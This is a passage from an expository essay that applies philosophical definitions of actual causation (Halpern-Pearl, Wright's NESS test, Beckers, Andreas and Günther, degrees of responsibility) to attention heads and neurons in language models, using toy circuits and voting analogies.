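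Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, give up exactness instead. They sample candidate causes and sets to hold fixed, and score a candidate by how strongly the sampled interventions reveal its effect. The score is graded, so a dependence that appears only under a far-fetched contingency can count for less. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause in Halpern's sense.

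In their benchmark, which allowed an hour of computing on inexpensive hardware, exact enumeration timed out at 17 variables. Sampling reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on the settings, and still attributed 85% of cases correctly at 89 variables. Their applications include bank lending, an epidemic model and house valuation, but not the internal components of a language model.

Sampling witnesses can miss a dependence that only a few of them reveal. Urbaniak and colleagues lost little accuracy by searching only small sets, because in their benchmark adding variables to a successful witness never made it fail. This may not hold in a transformer, where freezing one more component may block the route by which the candidate affects the answer. A random set of the 27 components after head 9.9 is likely to include some that compensate for the head's loss and some that carry its influence,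 so freezing that set may show no effect even if 9.9 is a cause.

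## Testing for a cause by sufficiency

Halpern and Pearl look for circumstances in which changing a component would change the answer. An older approach is based on sufficiency. It counts a component as a cause if the component and some other conditions that actually held were together sufficient for the answer, and those other conditions were not sufficient without it. On the simplest version of this test, each head in the either-or model is a cause by itself, whereas under Halpern's 2015 definition each is only part of a cause.

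### The INUS condition and the NESS test

In an example from *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965), investigators blame a house fire on a short circuit. The short circuit, nearby flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were together sufficient for the fire, but the material and the lack of a sprinkler would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient alone, because nothing would have burned without the flammable material. It was also not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*.

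More formally, A is an INUS condition of an outcome if the outcome occurs exactly when

(A and X) or Z

and neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X is the rest of A's sufficient condition, and Z covers all the other ways of producing the outcome. In the either-or model, A is sufficient by itself, so there is no X. Mackie says that such an event is "at least an INUS condition".

Mackie does not conclude that it is a cause, though. He thinks that when we say one event caused another, we often imply that no other sufficient condition was present, unless it also included the cause. Neither head meets this requirement, because the other was also active. Mackie gives the example of a cricketer whose injury does meet it. The injured player cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either of these would have lost the match on its own, and the injury was part of both sufficient conditions,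 so it caused the defeat. An S-inhibition head would also meet the requirement if two name movers both needed it and either could produce the answer without the other.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a similar test because the but-for test used in law fails in cases of redundant causation. His NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test counts an event as a cause if some set of actual conditions was sufficient for the effect and would not have been sufficient without that event. It omits the requirement about other sufficient conditions. *The NESS Account of Natural Causation* (Wright, 2011) defends the test against its critics.

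In the either-or model, the set containing only A = 1 is sufficient for Y = 1, because Y is 1 whatever the value of B. Removing A leaves an empty set, which does not guarantee Y = 1. A is therefore a cause, and so is B by the same argument. The but-for test would require each head to be necessary for the answer itself, but this test requires only that the head's own set would not be sufficient without it.

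### How an idle backup passes the test

This reasoning gives the wrong result in the triggered-backup model. The backup is ready (R = 1), which guarantees the answer, because the primary head writes it if P = 1 and the backup writes it if P = 0. The set containing only R = 1 is therefore sufficient, and removing R = 1 makes it insufficient. By the NESS test as stated so far, the backup's readiness caused the answer, although the backup did nothing.

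Halpern discusses the same difficulty using an example from Wright. Victoria drinks tea that Paula has poisoned, but Sharon shoots Victoria dead before the poison takes effect. Drinking poisoned tea is sufficient for death, yet it did not kill her. Wright replies that the poison was a cause only if Victoria was still alive when it took effect. Halpern agrees that this fact is crucial but does not see how the test accounts for it. Once Victoria has drunk the tea, she dies whether or not she lives long enough for the poison to work, so the set of conditions is sufficient without Wright's extra one.

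Halpern therefore requires a set to stay sufficient when we add any other facts about what actually happened. If we add B = 0 to R = 1, the equation for Y becomes

Y = P or 0 = P

and the answer is no longer guaranteed, because P could be 0. R is not a cause. P = 1 still guarantees Y = 1 after we add B = 0, R = 1 or both, so P is a cause.

One of the problems with Halpern's version, which he points out himself, is that it requires a set to be sufficient in every context. If bad weather would have cancelled an election, no set of votes guarantees a winner in every context, so the definition implies that no vote caused the result, even if the weather was fine. Likewise, hardly any set of activations in a language model would guarantee "Mary" on every possible prompt. Halpern suggests considering only a chosen set of contexts, which for a network could be a stated range of prompts.

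In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, Beckers (2020) identifies another problem. If the backup is always ready and the primary is silent, the backup writes the answer, and the answer depends on the backup's output. But one of the two heads will always write the answer, so even the empty set is sufficient for it, and the backup's output is not a necessary element of any sufficient set. Halpern's version therefore implies that the backup's output was not a cause.

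### Causal sufficiency, one equation at a time

Wright's own solution is to narrow the meaning of "sufficient". If we know that Victoria drank the poison, we can deduce that she will die, but that deduction doesn't trace how her death came about. Conditions are causally sufficient for an effect only if they complete the "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is the effect, and the effect follows immediately.

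Beckers turns this into a two-part formal definition by treating each structural equation as a summary of causal laws. The equation Y = P or B contains two laws for Y = 1: P = 1 produces it, and B = 1 produces it.

- *Direct cause*: C directly causes E if C's actual value and some other actual values, W, are enough for E's own equation to give E's actual value, whatever all the other variables are, and W is not enough without C.
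- *Cause*: C causes E if a chain of direct causes leads from C to E.

P is a direct cause of the answer because P = 1 makes Y equal 1 whatever B is. R is not a direct cause because it does not appear in the equation for Y. If we set R to 1 and both P and B to 0, then Y is 0. R could only cause Y indirectly through B, but R is not a direct cause of B, and B is not a direct cause of Y.

1. From R = 1 to B = 0: the equation is B = R and not P, so P = 1 is enough to keep B at 0. R = 1 contributes nothing to this, since it is one of the conditions for B to be 1.
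2. From B = 0 to Y = 1: B = 0 does not guarantee the answer by itself. If we add P = 1 to the set, the set is sufficient, but it would also be sufficient without B.

Every link in the chain has to use values that the variables actually had, so the chain breaks because B was 0. It would have held if B had been 1.

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, object that this kind of solution risks circularity, because it explains causation by a special kind of sufficiency that already involves causation. The objection matters if we want to say what causation is, but much less if we only want to know which events in a neural network caused a particular output, because we already have the network's equations. Fumerton and Kress also note that the NESS test presupposes determinism. A model that samples its output violates this assumption, but its scores are still a fixed function of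 the prompt, so we can use the test to find what caused "Mary" to have the highest score.

Chains create a further problem. Suppose that a head h pushes the right name down far enough to lose, but another head g reads h's output and restores the name. In equations that Beckers uses for a similar purpose,

g = h; Y = g or not h

When h is 1, h causes g to be active and g causes the right answer. So h counts as a cause of the right answer, even though h only put that answer at risk and the answer would have been the same without it.

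To avoid such verdicts, Beckers's *counterfactual NESS* definition adds a condition about routes. C causes E along a route only if C could have had another value that would not have caused E along that route or a shorter version of it. In the earlier case, setting h to 0 would produce the right answer directly, which is the original route with g left out, so h is not a cause. In the triggered-backup model, the primary head P produces the answer directly, but its silence would have produced the answer through B. The route through B is not a shorter version of the direct route, so P is still a cause.

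Whether this condition is met depends on how finely we divide the network into variables. We could add a variable, d, for the copy of h's output that goes directly to the logits, so that Y = g or not d. The silence of h would then produce the answer through d, which is not on the original route through g, so h would become a cause again. Transformer researchers often treat that copy as a separate variable.

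### Twelve combinations of sufficiency and necessity

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, takes a more systematic approach. He distinguishes three strengths of sufficiency.

- *Direct*: the set guarantees the effect whatever values all the other variables have.
- *Strong*: the set guarantees the effect through a network of intermediate variables, whose values it also guarantees, whatever the variables outside that network do.
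- *Weak*: the set guarantees the effect if we leave all the other variables to follow their equations.

Each kind can apply in every context or only in the actual one, which makes six notions of sufficiency. Necessity can be *contrastive*, meaning that the set would not be sufficient if the candidate had some other value, or *minimal*, meaning that the set would not be sufficient without the candidate. Combining the six notions of sufficiency with the two of necessity gives twelve definitions of a cause, several of which are equivalent.

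| Sufficiency | With contrastive necessity | With minimal necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, actual context | Equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition | Impossible to satisfy |
| Weak, every context | Counts preempted backups as causes | Misses some causes that pass the but-for test |
| Strong, either version | Beckers's preferred definition | Counts some events that make no difference |
| Direct, either version | Counts only variables in the effect's own equation | The same definition |

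The first row shows that Halpern's 2015 definition is also a sufficiency test, but its sufficiency condition is always met, because restoring actual values in the actual context always reproduces the actual effect. Only the necessity condition separates causes from non-causes. The test in the second row, which combines weak sufficiency with contrastive necessity, wrongly counts the idle backup as a cause, because R = 1 guarantees the answer in every context and R = 0 does not.

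Beckers prefers strong sufficiency with contrastive necessity partly because the other new definitions fail in these ways. He tested them mainly on Halpern and Pearl's own examples and followed their intuitions as far as possible, so as not to favour his own. He also thinks that his choice is more consistent. Suppose that a head X writes information that only the primary head P can use, and that either P with this information or a backup, B, can produce the answer:

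Y = (X and P) or B; B = not P

On one prompt, X is active but P is inactive, so the backup writes the answer and no component uses X's information. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, X is still part of a cause, because changing X and P together removes the answer. With both changed, P switches the backup off but has no information from X to use. If the backup were active for a reason unrelated to P, X would not be part of a cause. Under Beckers's definition, X is a cause if and only if P is active, regardless of what controls the backup.

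His definition gives the expected results for the first two small models. In the either-or model, A = 1 guarantees the answer whatever the value of B, and A = 0 does not, so each head is a cause by itself. In the triggered-backup model, P is a cause for the same reason. R is not, because it guarantees the answer without guaranteeing whether B is on or off, so it does not work through a network of actual values.

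In the cancelling-paths model, L = 3c + r, and the model chooses the right token if L is above 0. If r can range from −1.7 to 1.0, then L is at least 1.3 when c = 1 but can be as low as −1.7 when c = 0. So c = 1 is a cause of the right token, including under the counterfactual NESS definition. The opposing contribution, r = −1.7, is not a cause, because c = 1 is sufficient without it. As with Halpern's definition, this verdict would change if r could fall to −4, because c = 1 would then be sufficient only together with r = −1.7.

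### Removing the information that the answer occurred

Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, keep all the equations but discard enough facts about what happened that we can no longer tell whether the effect occurred. They then put the candidate cause back and see whether the effect follows. A candidate is a cause if it meets three conditions.

- The candidate and the effect both occurred.
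- Some selection of the actual facts leaves the effect open, and setting the candidate to its actual value then guarantees the effect. This must remain true if we also fix any other variables at their actual values.
- No selection that leaves the effect open would allow the candidate's absence to guarantee the effect.

In the either-or model we have to forget both heads, because remembering either one would already determine Y. Setting A to 1 then guarantees Y = 1, while setting it to 0 leaves Y open. So A is a cause, and so is B. Andreas and Günther also count the pair as a cause, as we might say that two soldiers who fired together caused a prisoner's death.

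In the triggered-backup model, we can again forget everything. Setting R to 1 guarantees the answer, as it did in the original trap, but the second condition also requires that it still do so when we fix B at 0. With B at 0, the answer depends on P, which we have forgotten, so R is not a cause. Setting P to 1 guarantees the answer whatever else we fix, so P is a cause.

The third condition covers switches, such as a lever that sends a train down one of two tracks to the same station. Andreas and Günther deny that moving the lever causes the train to arrive, because leaving it alone would have brought the train there equally well. Similarly, a head that only determined which of two equally capable name movers copied "Mary" would not be a cause of the answer.

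Their framework uses variables with two values, so we have to simplify the cancelling-paths model. Let o be 1 when the later components oppose the answer (r = −1.7) and 0 when they support it (r = 1.0). Then

o = c; Y = c or not o

These equations make Y equal 1 whether c is 1 or 0. However much we forget, we still know that the answer was right, so nothing counts as a cause of it, including c. Andreas and Günther likewise conclude that the boulder in Hitchcock's example, which endangered the hiker but also made him duck, did not cause his survival.

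This verdict depends on treating the rest of the network as fixed. Other components contribute the 1.0 that remains when c is absent. If they might have contributed −0.2 instead, the margin in that case would be 0.1 with c and −0.2 without it. Then, if we leave their contribution unspecified, the answer is guaranteed only when c is set to 1, so c is a cause. The triggered-backup model has the same sensitivity. If we drop R and assume that the backup is always ready, one of the two heads always writes the answer, and P is no longer a cause. Researchers using this analysis should therefore include a variable for each background condition that could realistically have been different.

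Andreas and Günther admit that their analysis cannot tell apart cases with the same equations, such as two matches that start a fire and an antidote given to someone nobody poisoned. They think the solution is to distinguish events from absences, not to add information about what is normal. This distinction would be hard to apply to a transformer, because a head always outputs some vector, so "absent" would need a definition.

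### What restoring an activation can show

Researchers already run a kind of sufficiency test when they copy one activation from a clean run into a corrupted run. In Beckers's terms, this tests weak sufficiency in a single context, the corrupted prompt. The test would be uninformative on the clean prompt, because setting a component to the value it already has changes nothing. The result therefore depends on the background that the corrupted prompt supplies.

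Restoring one member of an either-or pair tests whether that member is sufficient for the right answer. The corrupted run has A = 0 and B = 0 and gives the wrong answer. Restoring A gives the right answer with B still at 0, and the clean run gives the right answer with both at 1. A = 1 is therefore sufficient whatever the value of B. The corrupted run also shows that the right answer isn't guaranteed without A, so A meets all the requirements of the NESS test in this two-valued model.

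Restoring the primary head also brings back the answer, but B is 0 in both the clean run and the restored run. We would need another run with both heads active to show that P is sufficient whatever B does. This is worth checking in a real network, where a second head that writes the same name could disturb later components.

Restoring the dormant backup's output has no effect. This correctly suggests that the backup did not produce the original answer, but it does not show whether the backup could produce one. Restoring R is more misleading because it brings the answer back by switching the backup on, so the experiment has the same flaw as the plain NESS test.

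The definitions suggest repeating each successful restoration while also fixing later components at their clean values. If we restore R and hold B at 0, the answer disappears again, so R worked only by activating B, which was inactive in the clean run. If we restore P instead and hold B at 0, the answer stays. We should try different sets of later components, because fixing all of them at their clean values could restore the answer by itself.

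### Why sufficiency is more than correlation

Mueller doubted that researchers could find evidence for theories of this sort beyond strong correlation. The doubt is reasonable if "sufficient" means only that one thing always follows another. Suppose an upstream head activates both a name mover and a third head that has no effect on the answer. The third head could be active exactly when the model writes "Mary", so it would look sufficient for the answer to someone who only observed the model.

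Beckers instead defines sufficiency by intervention, which means setting the variable to a value and working out what follows. If we switch on the third head while the upstream head is off, "Mary" does not appear, so the third head is not sufficient. Intervening after the primary heads are removed also distinguishes the backup from the irrelevant component in Gong and colleagues' proof.

The harder problem is that a sufficient set has to produce the outcome whatever the remaining components do. Even if each of the other 143 heads in GPT-2 small had only two possible outputs, there would be about 10⁴³ combinations to check. One failure proves that a set is not sufficient, but proving sufficiency by testing requires a success on every combination. Halpern's dependence condition is easier to confirm by testing because it needs only one successful witness, whereas refuting it requires ruling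 out every possible witness.

Random testing can still support a weaker claim. If a set produces the answer in every one of 1,000 randomly chosen combinations, we can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 0.3% of all possible combinations. Strobel and colleagues calculate bounds on the output of small networks, and their method could prove sufficiency if someone extended it to attention layers.

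### Disagreements with Halpern and Pearl

The table compares Halpern's 2015 definition with the two main alternatives. The switch is a head that determines which of two name movers copies the name, and each name mover has its own variable.

| Candidate | Halpern (2015) | Beckers's preferred definition | Andreas and Günther |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, either-or | Part of a cause | Cause | Cause |
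| A and B together, either-or | Cause | Not a cause, because each is one alone | Cause |
| P, triggered backup | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| R, triggered backup | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| c, cancelling paths | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| The switch | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |

Counting each either-or head as a cause by itself, as the 2001 and 2005 versions also do, matches how most people talk about two soldiers firing at once. But unlike the 2015 definition, it doesn't distinguish heads that are alternatives from heads that are both needed, so researchers who use one of the other definitions should also say which kind they found.

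For c and the switch, the definitions disagree about whether to allow frozen runs. Halpern's definition counts c as a cause because the answer changes if we remove c but keep the opposition it caused. Beckers's definition allows the same combination, since a sufficient set has to produce the answer whatever value r takes. Andreas and Günther's definition excludes it, because no selection of actual facts combines c's absence with opposition that only c could produce. Their verdict is closer to what an ordinary ablation would show, while the other two are closer to c's direct contribution.

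Another disagreement arises when one redundant head controls the other. In an example that Beckers takes from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders an obedient gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot at once. Any one shot would have been fatal. The death depends on the leader, because nobody would have fired without him. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the leader is therefore the only cause, and the other shooters are not part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this morally intolerable.

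A transformer would have the same structure if an early head wrote "Mary" strongly enough to determine the answer and also activated a later head that wrote "Mary" just as decisively. Under Halpern's definition, only the early head would be a cause, even if the later one added more to the margin. Both heads are causes under the definitions of Beckers and of Andreas and Günther, which seems to better describe how the model produced the answer.

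## When many components vote for the same output

In the either-or and triggered-backup models, one component is enough to produce the answer. Language models often seem instead to have many components that each raise the right token's score a little, and the token wins because the total is large enough. This resembles a landslide election, where removing any single vote would not change the result. Philosophers have argued about whether a single vote helps to cause a landslide, and much of what they say applies to networks, although an attention head differs from a voter in some important ways.

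### Evidence that models add up contributions

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studies how the language model Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads read mainly from the subject, the Colosseum, and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads read mainly from the relation, "in the country of", and promote many countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain", without favouring the right one. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the last position also promote countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest score because all of these components promote it, even though most of them would not have ranked it first on their own.

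Chughtai and colleagues classified the heads by splitting each head's direct effect on the correct token according to where in the prompt the head read from. In a subject head, the part from the subject was on average more than ten times the part from the relation. In a relation head, the ratio was reversed. Subject heads often promoted answers that didn't fit the question. One of them strongly promoted "basketball" even when the question was which country Michael Jordan was from.

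"Summing Up the Facts" calls a mechanism additive if several components independently raise the right token's score, the components differ in which other tokens they promote, and their summed contributions favour the right token even when a component alone would favour another. Two identical heads would not meet this definition, because they promote the same tokens.

An additive mechanism need not be redundant, as their toy example shows. A model must decide whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. For the number 12, the total is 0.5, and removing either circuit lowers it to −0.5, so both circuits pass the but-for test. A third circuit that also added 1 would turn this into the additive model with a threshold, in which no single removal changes the answer.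 Redundancy therefore depends on how far the total exceeds the threshold, compared with the size of each contribution.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern among individual neurons, mainly in Llama3-8B. Given "226 − 68 =", one neuron promotes the numbers from 150 to 180, because it responds to subtractions with answers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each of these neurons raises the score of "158" slightly, and together they make it the answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one simple rule of this kind, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

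They then set all the neurons for one rule to zero and tested the model on problems to which that rule applied. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. They say it did not fall further because some rules fail to apply on prompts where they should, and because other rules still promote the right answer. Removing neurons from several applicable rules at once lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer reduced it almost to zero. The 29-point drop means that one rule's neurons, taken together, passed the but-for test on about three in ten of the problems, so the same mechanism can be redundant on some prompts but not others.

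Later work both supports and complicates the account of arithmetic. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared arithmetic problems written in symbols, in words and in Python code. They found a compact set of neurons that mattered in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. But on average only 31% of the shared neurons followed the same kinds of rule in every format. Naganna and colleagues call the shared neurons sufficient for arithmetic in the later MLPs. Their test held the other neurons in those MLPs at average values and left the attention heads and earlier layers intact, so it covers only one setting of the remaining components. They also list rival accounts of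 arithmetic, including one based on geometric representations of numbers.

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) covers a case in which the votes conflict. To decide whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m, the models tested seemed to combine a cue from the numbers with a cue from the units, rather than convert both lengths to the same unit. The numbers favour 110 cm and the units favour 1.2 m. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the cues are worth 1.96 and −2.00, so the true margin is only −0.04. Accuracy dropped sharply in such close cases.

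In one model, the true margin explained 69% of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one answer, but only 2% in close cases. Two simpler cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 82% overall and 76% in close cases. Changing the activations that carried these cues also shifted the answers, so the evidence is more than correlational.

The evidence on factual recall has changed less. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still describe recall as several mechanisms combining additively, although their experiments address a different question. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that changing the relation in a prompt changes which heads read from the subject, and that these heads matter for the answer. Subject heads may therefore depend more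 on the question than the misfiring examples suggest. Chughtai and colleagues had already allowed that these heads could depend on it to some extent indirectly, through their attention.

### Seven heads and one answer

Suppose that seven heads contribute to the margin for "Mary" over "John" and that nothing else in the network favours either name.

| Head | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
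| Contribution | +1.2 | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The heads' contributions add up to a margin of 2.6, so the model outputs "Mary". We assume that removing one head does not change what the others contribute. Removing head 1, which contributes the most, leaves a margin of 1.4, so the model still outputs "Mary". Therefore no single head is a but-for cause of the token, although every head is a but-for cause of the exact margin.

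To change the token, we have to remove heads that contribute more than 2.6 in total. If we keep head 1, the other four positive heads contribute only 2.2, and if we keep head 2, the others contribute only 2.5, so every flipping set must include both. Heads 1 and 2 contribute 2.1, so we need more than 0.5 from the rest. Head 3 provides this alone, and heads 4 and 5 provide it together. The minimal flipping sets are {1, 2, 3}, which leaves a margin of −0.1, and {1, 2, 4, 5}, which leaves −0.2.

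We can also ask which sets of heads guarantee "Mary" whether we keep or remove the other heads. The hardest case for a set is when we remove all the other positive heads and keep both negative heads. The set then has to contribute more than 0.8.

| Smallest sufficient set | Contribution | Margin with only the negative heads added |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| {2} | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| {3, 4} | 1.0 | 0.2 |
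| {3, 5} | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Heads 4 and 5 together contribute only 0.7, so they are not sufficient without head 3.

Each list determines the other. If we leave any sufficient set intact, "Mary" still wins, so a flipping set must contain at least one head from every sufficient set. Once we have removed a head from every sufficient set, the remaining positive heads cannot outweigh the negative ones. The flipping sets are therefore the minimal sets that contain a head from every sufficient set. To remove a head from each of {1}, {2}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}, we have to remove heads 1 and 2, along with either head 3 or both heads 4 and 5.

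This relation holds because removing a positive head never raises the margin. It can fail when later components compensate for removed heads, since removing one more head might then restore the answer.

No head responds to another here, so freezing heads at their actual values makes no difference, and the causes under Halpern's 2015 definition are the two flipping sets. Each of heads 1 to 5 is in at least one of these sets, so each is part of a cause. Under the NESS test, each of these five heads is a cause by itself, because it is a necessary element of one of the smallest sufficient sets. Heads 6 and 7 are not causes under either definition, since removing them only raises the margin.

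These results depend on using removal as the contrast. Suppose we instead replace a head's output with its output on a partner prompt that swaps the two names. A head that copied "Mary" would then copy "John", which reverses the sign of its contribution. Reversing head 1 lowers the margin by 2.4, to 0.2, which doesn't flip the token. Reversing heads 1 and 2 lowers it to −1.6, which flips the token without changing head 3. Reversing head 1 together with any other positive head also flips it.

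The sufficient sets grow as the flipping sets shrink. Head 1 no longer guarantees the answer, because reversing the other four positive heads would give a margin of 1.2 − 2.2 − 0.8 = −1.8. Whether head 1 was enough for the answer therefore depends on which outputs we allow the other heads to have.

### Degrees of responsibility

A list of causes treats head 5 the same as head 1, although head 1 contributed four times as much. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed grading causes by degree of responsibility. A candidate cause's degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the candidate. The degree is 1 for an event that passes the but-for test and 0 for an event that is not a cause.

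In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) explains the measure with an election between two candidates. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five voters have to change sides before the result is 6–5 and depends on each remaining supporter, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5 from the start, no one has to change sides, and each of the winner's six voters has a degree of 1.

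In our example, removing head 1 changes the token only after we remove heads 2 and 3, which leaves a margin of 1.1. Because two other changes are needed, head 1 has a degree of 1/3, as do heads 2 and 3. For head 4, we first have to remove heads 1, 2 and 5, which leaves a margin of 0.2, so heads 4 and 5 each have a degree of 1/4.

The size of a head's contribution matters to the measure only where it affects the count. Head 1 contributed twice as much as head 3, but they have the same degree. The degrees also aren't shares of a whole, since they add up to 1.5 here and to 6 in the 6–5 election. Head 6 reduced support for the answer but scores 0, the same as a head that did nothing. If we reverse heads instead of removing them, all five positive heads have a degree of 1/2, because no single reversal changes the token, but reversing head 1 together with any other positive head does.

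The degrees also depend on the choice of variables. If we treated head 1 as two components that each add 0.6, the smallest flipping set would have four members instead of three. The degrees of heads 2 and 3 would fall from 1/3 to 1/4, although the network's computation would not change.

Voting theory has other measures, such as the Banzhaf measure, which is the probability that a vote is critical to the result (Beisbart and Bovens 2009). To apply it to a positive head, we can leave the negative heads in place and suppose that each of the other four positive heads is equally likely to be in or out. The table shows in how many of the 16 combinations the token depends on each head.

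| Head | Contribution | Fewest other removals | Degree of responsibility | Combinations in which the token depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.2 | 2 | 1/3 | 5 of 16 |
| 2 | +0.9 | 2 | 1/3 | 5 of 16 |
| 3 | +0.6 | 2 | 1/3 | 3 of 16 |
| 4 | +0.4 | 3 | 1/4 | 1 of 16 |
| 5 | +0.3 | 3 | 1/4 | 1 of 16 |

This measure separates head 3 from heads 1 and 2. But it gives combinations that never occurred the same weight as those that did, so it better describes a head's general power to affect the answer than its role on one prompt. Beisbart and Bovens themselves prefer a measure that traces causal connections.

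Halpern also distinguishes responsibility from blame, which averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations they consider possible. Ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one of them has live bullets, though none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Heads have no beliefs, so this definition of blame doesn't apply to them. A researcher unsure which causal model fits the network could still average a head's degree of responsibility across the candidate models.

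### Votes for a losing token

Livengood (2013) pointed out in *Actual causation and simple voting scenarios* that elections with more than two candidates are a problem for the Halpern-Pearl definition. In an example that Halpern takes from Livengood, 17 people vote for candidate A, two vote for B and nobody votes for C. Under the 2005 version of the definition, each vote for B is a cause of A's victory. To see why, suppose that eight of A's supporters had voted for C instead, so that A led C by 9 to 8. A would still win if both of B's supporters voted for B, but would only tie if one of them switched to C. If C had not been an option, the votes for B would not have counted as causes.

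The 2015 version avoids this result. Eight of A's supporters could have defeated A on their own by switching to B rather than C. Seven could not have, even if B's supporters had also changed their votes, because A would still have had 10 of the 19 votes. The smallest sets of changes that defeat A therefore never include a change by one of B's supporters.

The same question arises for heads that misfire. Suppose three heads each add 1 to the logit for "Mary", while a fourth, j, adds 1.2 to the logit for "John". If we test j by removing it, j cannot be a cause of the answer "Mary", because removing it only lowers the score for "John". But suppose we instead copy in outputs from another prompt, on which each of the four heads promotes a third name, "Anna", by the same amount as before.

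| Outputs replaced | "Mary" | "John" | "Anna" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.2 | 0 | "Mary" |
| j | 3 | 0 | 1.2 | "Mary" |
| One "Mary" head | 2 | 1.2 | 1 | "Mary" |
| One "Mary" head and j | 2 | 0 | 2.2 | "Anna" |

Neither replacement changes the answer alone, but the two together do, so j is part of a cause of "Mary" even under the 2015 version. In the election, changes to B's votes were unnecessary because A's supporters could switch to B. Likewise, if a "Mary" head switched to "John", "John" would lead by 2.2 to 2, and the answer would change without any change to j. But the contrast prompt does not produce that switch. An experiment that uses a single contrast prompt can therefore make a head that promoted a losing token look like a cause.

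The verdict is less strange if we specify the rival output. Replacing j raises the margin of "Mary" over "John" from 1.8 to 3, so j did not help "Mary" against "John". The same replacement lowers the margin of "Mary" over "Anna" from 3 to 1.8, so j did help "Mary" against "Anna", even if only by not promoting "Anna".

The choice of rival can also hide a component's contribution. Chughtai and colleagues criticise the study of the name-mover circuit for this reason. A component that promotes "Mary" and "John" equally has no effect on the margin between them, so that margin shows how the model chooses between the two names but not how it settles on a name rather than some other word. A relation head that promotes every country equally adds nothing to the margin of "Italy" over "Spain", but it may add a lot to the margin of "Italy" over "Rome".

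In another of Livengood's cases, Jack and Jill live in an overwhelmingly Republican district and don't vote, and the Republican wins. Jack would normally have voted Republican but thought his vote would make no difference. Jill would normally have voted Democrat but was disgusted by the process. Under a simple model, both abstentions are causes of the Republican victory, because either person could have changed the result by voting Democrat if the election had been close enough. Halpern replies that voting Democrat would have been normal for Jill but very abnormal for Jack, so Jill's abstention is a much better candidate for a cause.

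A similar distinction could apply to heads that contribute nothing on a particular prompt. A head's lack of contribution helps to explain why the model predicted "Mary" if the head usually promotes the repeated name, "John", but not if it usually promotes "Mary".

Livengood also notes that people say Ralph Nader cost Al Gore the US presidency in 2000, but not that Gore cost Nader it. Normality may again explain the difference. Lang (2026), in *Causality, Harm, and Elections*, gives a clearer example from France in 2002. Lionel Jospin missed the second round because he came third with 16.18% of the vote, just behind Jean-Marie Le Pen with 16.86%. Jospin would probably have gone through if any one of several other candidates had stayed out. Yet most people blamed Christiane Taubira, who won only 2.32%. Lang suggests that this is because her small party usually supported Jospin's, which made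 her candidacy unusual.

Tokens cannot split the vote in this way. A voter has to take a vote from one candidate to give it to another, but a head can promote many tokens at once. Removing "Anna" from the vocabulary would not change the logits for "Mary" or "John", so the mere presence of a third token cannot change which of the two scores higher. A head can still lower the probability of "Mary" by promoting a rival or by reducing the logit for "Mary" itself.

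### Whether a term in a sum is a cause of the sum

On the but-for test, nobody's vote causes an 11–0 victory. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (Brennan and Sayre-McCord, 2014) describes the usual contrast with an election won by one vote, where the winning votes are jointly sufficient and individually necessary, so we can say that each of those voters brought about the result. The philosopher Alvin Goldman rejected the but-for test as a guide to voting. According to Wikisum's *Goldman*, a set of student notes on his work, he held that voters bear partial causal responsibility for an outcome. On this view, heads 1 to 5 would each be a partial cause of "Mary", which agrees with the NESS test.

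Berker (2025), in the workshop draft *How Your Vote Determines a Winner*, argues that both sides wrongly treat votes as causes of a result. Votes ground the result, which means that they make it the case without causing it. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow, but no process carried an effect from his body to her. If four of the five people in a room are right-handed, those four facts make it true that most people in the room are right-handed. Berker thinks that votes and majorities are related in the same way.

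The but-for test is a poor guide to grounding. If two people are in a room, each one's presence makes it true that somebody is there, even though it would still be true if that person left. When a committee of five passes a measure by 4–1, any three of the four "yes" votes are enough for a majority, and each "yes" vote belongs to three of the four possible groups of three. Berker concludes that each vote helped to determine the result, even though the measure would have passed without it.

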